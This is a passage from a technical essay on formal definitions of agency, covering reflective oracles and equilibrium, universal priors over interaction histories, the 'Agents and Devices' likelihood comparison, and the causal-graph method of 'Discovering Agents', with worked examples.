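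Whether the agents reach equilibrium depends on what they know. The 2016 paper claimed that players who know they are in a particular repeated game converge to equilibrium, and that this follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they supplied the missing proof.

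If the players don't know the game, Bayesian agents can get stuck with a poor strategy. In an example from the 2016 paper, player 1 in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads and so wins only a third of the time. Player 2 could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but its prior assigns a very high probability to never being rewarded again if it departs from heads. It therefore expects more reward from always playing heads, and never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

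Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1. The agents may still have wrong beliefs about what would have happened in situations that never came up.

These results do not contradict John Nachbar's earlier proof that, in certain repeated games, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once, because the new class breaks one of them. That condition requires every randomising policy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class, which always chooses actions that the randomising policy takes with more than some minimum probability. The new class contains a policy that, in round $t$, uses the oracle to predict what the $t$-th program in a list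 of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on that list, so each eventually takes an action that this policy never would.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had raised a different problem. If someone adds a small random real number to each payoff in matching pennies, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their setting doesn't allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the ties exact. The reply is valid, but it makes the result look rather delicate.

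The players must also share one oracle. Different reflective oracles can settle the open cases differently, so two agents with different ones might not predict each other. An AI can't assume that an unfamiliar agent shares its oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say the assumption is hard to justify for people too, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

### One prior over the whole interaction

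AIXI puts its prior over environments and treats its own policy separately. Two recent proposals instead put a universal prior over whole interaction histories, so each hypothesis generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The proposals differ on whether the agent should learn from its own actions.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, thinks an agent's own actions should not count as evidence. Suppose two equally likely programs predict the same responses from the world, but one takes a certain action 90% of the time and the other 10%. The agent acts by sampling from the mixture and happens to take that action. If this counted as evidence, the weight of the first program would rise to 0.9, and the agent would take the action again with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. It would form a habit without learning anything about the world.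 Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay equal after the action because only observations change them.

Other people's actions reach the agent as observations, so they do count. The agent learns from them by imitation, and Ortega proves a bound on how far it strays from what the world would have produced in its place. In a lesson, for example, the teacher either gives the answer to a question or leaves it to the pupil. If the pupil has to answer with a fixed probability $\rho$, then

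$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t]\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

Here $D_t$ measures how far the pupil's answer probabilities are from the teacher's on the $t$-th question left to the pupil, and $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world. If the teacher's answers are deterministic, the bound also limits the expected number of wrong answers. With a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the pupil can expect at most 69 mistakes in total if $\rho=0.5$, and at most 624 if $\rho=0.9$.

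The bound holds only if chance decides who answers and the pupil cannot tell beforehand who it will be. It does not apply to a medical student who sees the consultant treat only the easy cases and then gets the hard ones.

This approach lets an observer act as a teacher would without choosing among the many reward functions that fit the teacher's behaviour. But the observer also copies the teacher's mistakes, since its target is whatever the teacher would have done. It can learn to continue the teacher's behaviour without separating what the teacher wants from what the teacher does.

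Meulemans and colleagues let the agent's own actions count as evidence. Their hypotheses are "universes" that contain the agent and everything else, including other agents that may run similar programs, so the agent's actions are a clue to what those other agents will do.

Suppose the agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent is sure that both players run the same program, with independent random bits. It considers two programs equally likely, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 10% of the time. The table shows how likely the agent thinks the other player is to cooperate, and the payoff it expects.

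| Agent's action | Counted as evidence | Not counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 82%, payoff 2.46 | 50%, payoff 1.50 |
| Defect | 18%, payoff 1.72 | 50%, payoff 3.00 |

The agent cooperates if it treats its own action as evidence of what the other player will do, as in evidential decision theory, and defects if it doesn't, as in causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist would object that cooperating doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it gives agents new ways to cooperate, and partly because current AI models also predict using conditional probabilities. Cooperating makes sense in this example only because the agent is right that the players are alike. If it cooperated with a player who always defects, it would get nothing.

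The universal prior favours such similarity without any added assumption. A universe with two agents that run the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description includes the program only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under this prior, the observer's policy always carries some information about the rest of the universe. The observer therefore starts with itself as a rough model of others. This could help it understand a copy of itself, but might mislead an AI about people until the AI had seen enough of them.

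Merging agent and environment doesn't solve the grain of truth problem, since the agent's own behaviour can still lie outside its hypotheses. To include it, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes and also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use. They prove that when the agents have a grain of truth, their play converges to a form of equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.

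### Prediction without identified agents

UAI gives an observer a very wide class of hypotheses and a prior over them, with proofs that the observer will learn to predict. Reflective oracles extend all three to worlds containing other agents as capable as the observer. But none of this requires the observer to know which parts of the world are agents.

In the 2016 construction, each agent faces a "subjective environment", which combines the game with everyone else's policies and sums over everything the agent doesn't see. To that agent, it is an ordinary environment. Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence to equilibrium for players who start out unaware that they have opponents. *Embedded Agency* calls it unfortunate when a theory divides the world into agents and non-agents and treats the agents specially. But an observer that is supposed to find out what people want needs that division.

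In matching pennies, player 1 may be unable to tell from prediction alone whether player 2 is an agent. In the equilibrium of a single round, each player plays heads half the time at random. If a machine tossing a fair coin replaced player 2, player 1 would see the same distribution of results, and the best prediction would still be 50% heads. Player 1 could find out more by playing heads every time for a while. A player who wanted to win would start to answer with tails, while the machine would keep playing at random.

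## Agents and devices: which description predicts better

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg propose a way to distinguish agents from devices in *Agents and Devices* (2018). An observer describes the same system in two ways and compares how well each description predicts its behavior. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. In an agent description, the system has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it. These are formal versions of Dennett's physical and intentional stances, and comparing them gives a probability that the system is an agent.

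The paper starts with three examples that go back to Dennett. The first is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that particular path, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent by this standard even if it does no planning.

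Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system, its inputs and its outputs, so their method addresses what makes something an agent but not where the agent begins and ends.

### The probability that a system is an agent

Let $x$ be the system's inputs and $y$ its outputs over $T$ steps. The observer has a set of device descriptions $d$ with prior weights $w_d$, and a set of utility functions $u$ with prior weights $w_u$. Each set gives a mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that its members assign to the observed outputs:

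$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_u(y\mid x)$ is the probability that an agent with utility function $u$ would behave this way. The observer initially considers "agent" and "device" equally likely, so Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}$$

Calculating $\pi_u$ is a form of Bayesian IRL, except that the observer adds up the goals instead of choosing between them. For each goal, the observer works out the best actions in each situation, then assumes that the agent is epsilon-greedy, except that its random choices never land on a best action. (Orseau and colleagues made this change to the usual definition because it makes the next step easier.)

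Suppose there are $A$ possible actions and exactly one is best at each step. The system takes the best action $T^+$ times and some other action $T^-$ times. For a known $\varepsilon$, the probability of this behaviour is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{T^+}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A-1}\right)^{T^-}$$

The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, so it averages over all values from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. The integral is a standard one, the Beta function, and the result is

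$$\pi_u(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{(A-1)^{T^-}}\cdot\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

The second fraction contains the factor $1/(T+1)$ because, if every error rate is equally likely, so is every number of mistakes from 0 to $T$. The binomial coefficient counts the orders in which those mistakes could occur, which are also equally likely. If several actions tie for best, $A-1$ becomes the number of actions that are not best, and the observer also divides by the number of tied actions whenever the system takes one of them.

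Suppose a robot has four possible actions and moves right ten times along a corridor towards a charger. Moving right is the single best action at every step. If the goal is to reach the charger, the formula gives these ten moves a probability of $1/11$. If the observer considers four goals equally likely and only this one fits, the agent mixture gives the moves a probability of about $1/44$.

The device predictor in the paper learns how often the system takes each action in each context. In a single context, where action $i$ occurs $T_i$ times, it gives the behaviour a probability of

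$$\frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_i!}{(T+A-1)!}$$

For ten moves to the right, this is $6/1716$, or $1/286$. The posterior probability that the robot is an agent is therefore

$$\frac{1/44}{1/44+1/286}\approx 0.87$$

Calculating the probabilities one step at a time shows where the difference comes from. The device predictor gives the first move a probability of $1/4$, the second $2/5$, and so on up to $10/13$. Under the correct goal, the agent description gives $1/2$, then $2/3$, and so on up to $10/11$. The agent description learns faster because it has to learn only an error rate, while the device predictor has to learn the probabilities of four actions.

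A single wrong move among the ten would reduce the posterior for "agent" to 0.68. If the robot instead turned a corner halfway, and the device predictor treated the two halves as separate contexts, it would have to learn twice. It would then assign the ten moves a probability of $(1/56)^2$, and the posterior for "agent" would rise to 0.99.

The answer also depends on how many goals the observer considers. If there were 100 equally likely goals and only one fit, the agent description would have a posterior probability of 0.21 after the ten moves to the right. The robot would have to make 22 such moves for the two descriptions to be equally probable.

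### Trajectories in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle whose moves they chose themselves. The triangle moves around a walled grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. In the agent descriptions, the goal is to reach one of the balloons, and the observer calculates the best moves from the full map and the triangle's position. In the device descriptions, the triangle reacts only to its last action and the contents of the cell in front of it (a wall, empty space or one of the four balloons). This gives 24 contexts and about $2.8\times10^{14}$ possible rules that assign one action to each context.

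The table gives the negative log likelihood of each trajectory, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the mixture. Lower is better. The odds are calculated from these figures, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
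| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 100 billion to 1 for device |
| Changing goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

When the triangle runs in circles, a simple reactive rule predicts its movement well. The agent mixture predicts it worse than random guessing, which would score 34.66 over 25 steps with four possible actions.

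The triangle's roundabout route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than its direct route to the magenta one. The 30 unnecessary steps count against the agent description, but the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a reactive rule poorly explains how the triangle got there. The method can therefore recognise an agent that is far from perfect.

Orseau and colleagues think the impression that the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls" fades once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They print a gap of 17.24 between the agent and device descriptions, but their own likelihoods give 25.46. The observer considered only four goals, and avoiding walls was not one of them. The result shows that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, but an observer that considered more goals might have found one that fit.

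For the random moves, guessing would score 138.63, which beats both mixtures. The posterior for "device" is still 0.92, because the method divides all the probability between the two mixtures. The probability of "device" can therefore be high even when the observer has no good device description, as long as the agent descriptions are worse.

The comparison somewhat favors the agent descriptions. They include the map and the planning without penalty, while the devices have information about only one cell ahead. Potapov and Rodionov, by contrast, counted the second agent's learning algorithm and table of rewards against their two-agent model. Giving the device predictor the triangle's position would not necessarily remove the advantage. On a route that never visits the same cell twice, every step would be a new context, so the predictor would give each move a probability of $1/4$, the same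 as guessing.

### Changes of goal

In one trajectory, the triangle heads towards one balloon but turns before reaching it and goes to the green one. Under an agent description with a single fixed goal, much of this journey counts as error. That description scores 92.14, and the observer would conclude with odds of about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device. This would be a serious flaw in a method for recognising people, who often change their goals partway, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum pointed out in 2009.

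Orseau and colleagues solve this with a "switching prior", under which the agent changes its goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. The score improves from 92.14 to 30.30. The observer can't tell at first which balloon the triangle is now heading for, and becomes certain it is the green one only after the triangle enters the middle corridor.

The switching prior is a technique from data compression. Over 60 steps, four goals can follow one another in about $10^{36}$ different sequences, but the observer only needs to keep one weight per goal and update it at each step. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, prove that with a switching probability of $1/t$, describing a sequence of $n$ steps with $m$ changes among $N$ models costs at most

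$$(m+1)(\log_2 N+\log_2 n)\ \text{bits}$$

For one change among four goals in 60 steps, this is less than 16 bits, or about 11 in the table's units, compared with an improvement of 62 for the triangle.

Each change of goal lengthens the description, so the observer can't explain arbitrary behaviour as a series of short-lived goals. A change at step 50 adds about 5.3 units and guessing a move adds 1.39, so a new goal has to explain about four moves before it shortens the description. If someone changed goals more often than that, describing them as an agent would be no shorter than guessing each move.

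### Inverting AIXI

An observer that knows nothing about balloons needs larger sets of devices and goals. In the universal version of the method, the device mixture contains every computable device, weighted by the universal prior. The agent mixture weights utility functions in the same way. The supposed agent doesn't know its environment and learns about it from experience, as AIXI does.

This observer infers from an agent's actions which reward functions would have led AIXI to take them, so Orseau and colleagues call the method "inverting" AIXI. Like AIXI, the method is uncomputable. The observer assumes that the agent starts with the universal prior and learns perfectly, so it has only the goal to infer. If a robot started with an upside-down map, the observer would have to attribute its behaviour to an odd goal or to errors.

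A further problem comes from the invariance theorem, which states that changing the programming language changes the length of any shortest program by at most a constant. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that translates one language into the other. A device program can also contain an interpreter for agents. Suppose $c$ bits are enough for a program that reads a utility function and acts as an agent with that utility function would. For every agent with a utility function of $\ell(u)$ bits, there is then a device of $\ell(u)+c$ bits that behaves identically. It follows that

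$$M_d(y\mid x)\ \ge\ 2^{-c}M_g(y\mid x),\qquad P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+2^{-c}}$$

With $c=10$, the odds in favour of "agent" could never exceed 1,024 to 1, however long the observer watched. In a programming language with planning built in, $c$ might be only 2, and the probability could never exceed 0.8. (The argument doesn't apply to AIXI itself, which no program can interpret, but it applies to any agent that runs on a computer.)

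Conversely, we can turn a deterministic device into an agent by giving it a utility function that scores 1 whenever the agent does what the device would do. This also adds a roughly fixed number of bits to the description. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some combination of goal and beliefs, and they consider this a challenge for the approach in *Agents and Devices*.

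Collecting more data can make an observer less likely to identify an agent and its goal correctly. Suppose a person acts against their own goal one time in ten, in a pattern that would take a million bits to describe exactly. With four possible actions, the epsilon-greedy description needs about 0.63 bits per step to encode these mistakes, however much data there is, because it treats them as random. After about 1.6 million steps, the device description becomes shorter. An agent description can then match it only if its utility function rewards the mistakes. The observer therefore concludes either that the person is not an agent or that the person wants to make the mistakes.

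### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening the invariance theorem with a speed prior, which penalises devices for slow computation as well as for long programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant of their own, which gives a program $p$ that takes $t$ steps to produce the data a weight of

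$$\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t}$$

where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. A device that contains an interpreter for agents must now pay for the planning. If planning takes a million steps, this costs about 20 bits. If the amount of planning doubles with each step of behaviour, the device falls behind by another bit every time, and the odds in favour of "agent" can grow without limit. For agents that plan quickly, the improvement is much smaller.

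Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior is computable. But Filan and colleagues prove that neither version of the speed prior can be computed in polynomial time, so the observer still couldn't calculate it exactly for a long record.

The speed prior also creates a problem, because it penalizes devices for computing time but does not count the time agents spend planning. Suppose a device's program takes $2^{20}$ steps to run, and rewriting it as an agent adds 10 bits to its description. The prior penalizes the device by 20 bits for its running time and the agent by only 10 bits for its added length, so the agent has 1,024 times the weight. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that everything may then look like an agent.

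One proposal is to give each utility function a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$, which counts its length twice. For a utility function of 200 bits, this adds 200 bits to the penalty. That would stop the device in the example from passing as an agent, but it would also make agents with complicated goals harder to recognise, and people's goals are presumably complicated. Another option is to penalise agents for their planning time. But then an agent and the device that imitates it would receive about the same penalty for the same computation, which would bring back the original limit on the odds. For the evidence of agency to keep growing, agent descriptions have to be exempt from some penalty that applies to devices, and the observer has to decide how large that exemption is.

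### Small choices and a rock in a pipe

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, raises two objections to the method. The first is that some systems have so few possible behaviours that any description of them is already very short, and attributing a goal to them can't shorten it.

The formulas above confirm this. Suppose a robot comes to the same fork again and again and can only go left or right, with a charger always on the right. For two actions in one context, the device formula and the agent formula are identical:

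$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

The posterior stays at exactly 0.5, however many choices the robot makes, unless the situation changes. Suppose someone moves the charger to the left for half of 20 choices, the robot always goes to the charger, and the device predictor receives the charger's position as input. The device predictor has to learn the robot's behavior separately for each position, so it assigns the 20 choices a probability of $1/121$, while the agent description assigns them $1/21$. The posterior for "agent" rises to 0.85.

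The second objection, from Kenton and colleagues, is that a method that considers only what a system actually does might class a rock as an agent. If a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, its behaviour is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident.

The gridworld version of the method does make this mistake. Suppose the observer thinks the rock could stay put or move in one of three directions, and that "block the pipe" is one of four equally likely goals. If the rock stays put for ten steps, the calculation is the same as for the robot in the corridor, and the posterior for "agent" is again 0.87. After 100 steps, it is 0.998.

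This happens partly because the device predictor takes a long time to learn that the rock never moves. If the observer gives just 1% of the device mixture's prior weight to the rule "never moves", the posterior for "agent" is about 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000.

But using better devices doesn't fully answer the objection. A robot might wedge itself into the pipe to block it, but move if the pipe were wider. As long as the pipe stays the same, the robot and the rock produce the same record, so the method must give them the same probability of being an agent. Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects.

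### Agency relative to the observer

Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device. The posterior expresses how much sense it makes for a particular observer to call the system an agent, given that observer's biases and background knowledge. On this view, the observers who put the rock at 0.998 and 0.02 after long observation can both be right.

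*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a more general version of this claim. It argues that whether something is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, what we count as the source of its actions, which goals we treat as meaningful and which changes in behaviour we count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and we need some further principle to dismiss the goal as meaningless. The paper points out that the definition in *Discovering Agents* is relative too, because what it classes as an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later work.

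Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. Their test doesn't compare predictions, so it doesn't require choosing a set of rival devices, but the observer has to know how the system works inside.

The posterior partly preserves Dennett's view that the success of the intentional stance is objective. Two observers who assume the same devices, goals and priors will get the same answer from the same behaviour. But they may have good reasons to assume different devices, and this matters if an AI uses the method to decide whose wants to consider. Adding one simple rule to the device mixture was enough to reclassify the rock from an agent to a device. Adding a sufficiently detailed mechanical model of a person could reclassify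 the person in the same way, so an AI might recognise fewer people as agents as it got better at predicting them.

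## Agents as systems that adapt to what their actions do

An observer who can experiment could tell the rock in the pipe from the robot by widening the pipe, because only the robot would then move. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues (preprint 2022, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023), bases a definition of agency on such experiments. Roughly, an agent is something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

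Under this definition, an AI would not recognise fewer people as agents as it got better at predicting them. Even a perfect mechanical model of a person would predict that the person will take another route if someone closes the usual one, so the person would still count as an agent. A system with only two possible actions can also count as an agent, although its behaviour is too simple for a goal to shorten its description.

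### Causal graphs and mechanisms

The definition relies on structural causal models, Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect. Each model has a set of variables and an equation for each variable that determines its value from other variables and chance. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation, for instance by fixing its value. Turning a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't change the weather, so the graph has an arrow from the weather to the barometer but none back.

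The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) is sometimes on the side it didn't choose. It then either gets cheese or doesn't ($U$). The graph is $D\to X\to U$.

This graph would look the same if a coin toss determined $D$. Kenton and colleagues therefore add three mechanism variables, each of which determines how one of the original variables depends on those that feed into it. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be.

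Suppose the mouse plays many times and learns only from earlier runs. Pushing it to the left in a single run is an intervention on $X$, which the mouse cannot prepare for. Making the ice more slippery in every run is an intervention on $\tilde X$, and the mouse can learn about this change and alter its policy. If it does, the graph has an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.

Researchers who work with causal models commonly assume there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, air temperature depends on altitude by a physical law that is the same in flat and mountainous countries. Agents break this assumption, which makes it possible to detect them.

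### The mouse's choice

Let $p$ be the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and $q$ the probability that the cheese is on the right. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

In the paper, $p=0.75$ and $q=0.9$, so the probability is $0.675+0.025=0.70$. The table shows how some interventions would affect the mouse's choice.

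| Intervention | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese mostly on the left ($q=0.1$) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse usually slips ($p=0.25$) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese slightly more often on the right ($q=0.6$) | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

The advantage of going right is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so the choice reverses only when $p$ or $q$ crosses 0.5. An experimenter who changed $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't care about cheese. If $p$ were exactly 0.5, moving the cheese would never make a difference. The test therefore needs a wide range of interventions.

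### Ends and means

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but only the cheese is something it wants. To separate ends from means, Kenton and colleagues define "terminal" arrows. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects any other variable.
2. $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when $V$ no longer affects any other variable.

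The first test identifies what the agent wants for its own sake. To apply it to the ice, the experimenter could disconnect the mouse's position from the cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse would then have no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from $\tilde X$ is not terminal. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to disconnect, and the arrow from $\tilde U$ is terminal.

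The second test checks whether the response has a purpose. If the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square regardless of its choice, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese. The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ therefore passes this test too, and is terminal.

Some mechanisms respond to others without any such purpose. For example, a recommender system might choose articles to maximise predicted clicks, using a formula fitted to data from past users. If people began to react differently to articles, the fitted formula would change, even if the predictions had no effect on anything. So the formula fails the second test and does not count as a decision.

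The formula's dependence on people still matters for safety because the recommender may be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The graph with mechanisms contains a path from the way recommendations change people's opinions, through the prediction formula, to the recommender's policy. Tom Everitt and others had argued instead in 2021 that a recommender had no incentive to change its users' opinions if it was scored on clicks predicted from a model of their original opinions. A formula that didn't depend on data about how people react would avoid the problem, but the original graph doesn't show which kind the system uses.

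### From experiments to agents

The method has two main algorithms. Algorithm 1 discovers the graph. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, it varies the first while holding all other variables fixed, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. It then applies the two tests to each arrow between mechanisms.

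Algorithm 2 identifies the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility, and $X$ is neither. If there are no terminal arrows, the algorithm finds no agents, which corresponds to $N=0$ in Potapov and Rodionov's model.

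In a comment on the forum post presenting the paper, Kenton estimated that Algorithm 1's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but for each pair the algorithm must try every setting of the other variables before it can rule out an arrow. With ten two-valued variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 settings of the other eight variables for each pair. The paper mentions more efficient algorithms, which usually need extra assumptions.

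The resulting graph shows what an agent cares about but not what it prefers. A mouse that wanted to avoid cheese would also adapt to where the cheese is, so its graph would be identical to that of a mouse that wanted the cheese. An observer would have to look at which way the policy changed to tell the two apart.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct causal arrows, decisions, utilities and agents if the system meets five assumptions:

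1. Causal paths from decisions to utilities connect everything that belongs to one agent, and no two agents share a utility.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent acts optimally in every situation, given that the other agents do the same.
3. An agent with several equally good policies chooses between them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
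5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The paper treats the first assumption as the most restrictive and calls the others "more benign". That is reasonable for a simulation, where a programmer can rewrite any rule. Outside a simulation, the fifth assumption is probably the hardest to meet. The experimenter would need the ability to impose any policy on the mouse and any relationship between its choices and its position. With people, this would mean controlling their decisions and what follows from them.

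*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) argues that variables in real data often have no clearly defined interventions and can rarely be fully controlled. It considers when another variable can stand in for an intervention. For instance, a road closure might show whether commuters adapt, but a few closures would not provide all the changes that the theorem requires.

The second assumption is also demanding because it requires agents to know about every change and respond perfectly. Someone who flips a light switch during a power cut is still an agent. A system that fails to adapt may have no goal, or it may not have noticed the change. People are easier to test than mice in this respect because an experimenter can tell them what has changed.

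Algorithm 2 can still find a decision under weaker conditions. The model must include the utility or something on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. But without the stronger assumptions, the algorithm may also label other things as decisions.

The fourth assumption rules out these false positives. The proof uses this assumption to show that the algorithms label only decisions as decisions, so the theorem depends on assuming that only agents adapt in this way.

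### Separating and merging agents

The method can find more than one agent inside a single machine, such as the actor and the critic in an actor-critic system. In this reinforcement learning design, the critic estimates the reward for each action and the actor chooses an action based on those estimates. Suppose the critic estimates 2 for left and 5 for right, the actor goes right, and the reward is 4. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, which is 5. The critic's utility is minus the square of its error, which is −1.

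If someone changes how the world responds to actions, the critic revises its estimates. The actor responds to the change only through the critic, so if the estimates stay fixed, it keeps choosing the action with the highest estimate. Terminal arrows connect the actor and the critic to different utilities, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents.

Paul Christiano had pointed out that in a reasonable-looking graph of this system, only the critic is an agent. Someone analyzing that graph would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world or its reward, although the actor and critic together clearly are. A coarser model with fewer variables has one agent with an incentive to influence both. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate, so the number of agents depends on the model's level of detail. Kenton expected that the level of detail would not affect whether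 a system contains any agency, but said he had no results to show this.

The method can go wrong in several ways when a system breaks the first assumption. In an assistance game, for example, a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly. Because the two share a utility, Algorithm 2 classes them as a single agent. This is awkward for an AI meant to find people and adopt their goals, because the more completely it adopted someone's goals, the harder it would be for this method to tell the two apart. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers might separate them, but leave this to future work.

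The method can also split one agent into two. Suppose someone waters a garden to keep it green and practises the piano to play better, and neither activity affects the other. Algorithm 2 would find two agents. The paper justifies this on the grounds that no experiment could show whether one agent or two had made these independent decisions.

The method can also miss an agent. Suppose a passenger rates a taxi driver after a ride. The rating affects the driver's income, and the driving affects the passenger's comfort. The passenger's habit of giving careless drivers low ratings may encourage careful driving, but each rating comes too late to make that ride more comfortable. Because the passenger's decision has no causal path to the passenger's own utility, the method identifies the driver as an agent but treats the rating as a chance event.

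### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen policies

A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but it doesn't adapt to the consequences of its actions. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on when the room was too cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes, however, that some approaches in AI count a thermostat as a simple reflex agent.

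The same reasoning applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the system that includes the training process is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them". This helps in assessing a trained AI, since what the training process rewarded is evidence of what the AI will do. But a frozen policy that steers towards a harmful goal in many situations could be dangerous even if it doesn't count as an agent itself.

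Including the creation process can mislead an observer who wants to know whose goals to respect. Even Dennett's lectern passes the test if we include the carpenter, who would have built a different base if floors usually sloped, but the goal this reveals is the carpenter's. In the discussion of the Kenton and colleagues post, Everitt applied the same reasoning to a spinal reflex. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. An AI that took this literally might try to serve evolution's "goal" of reproduction instead of the person whose reflex it was.

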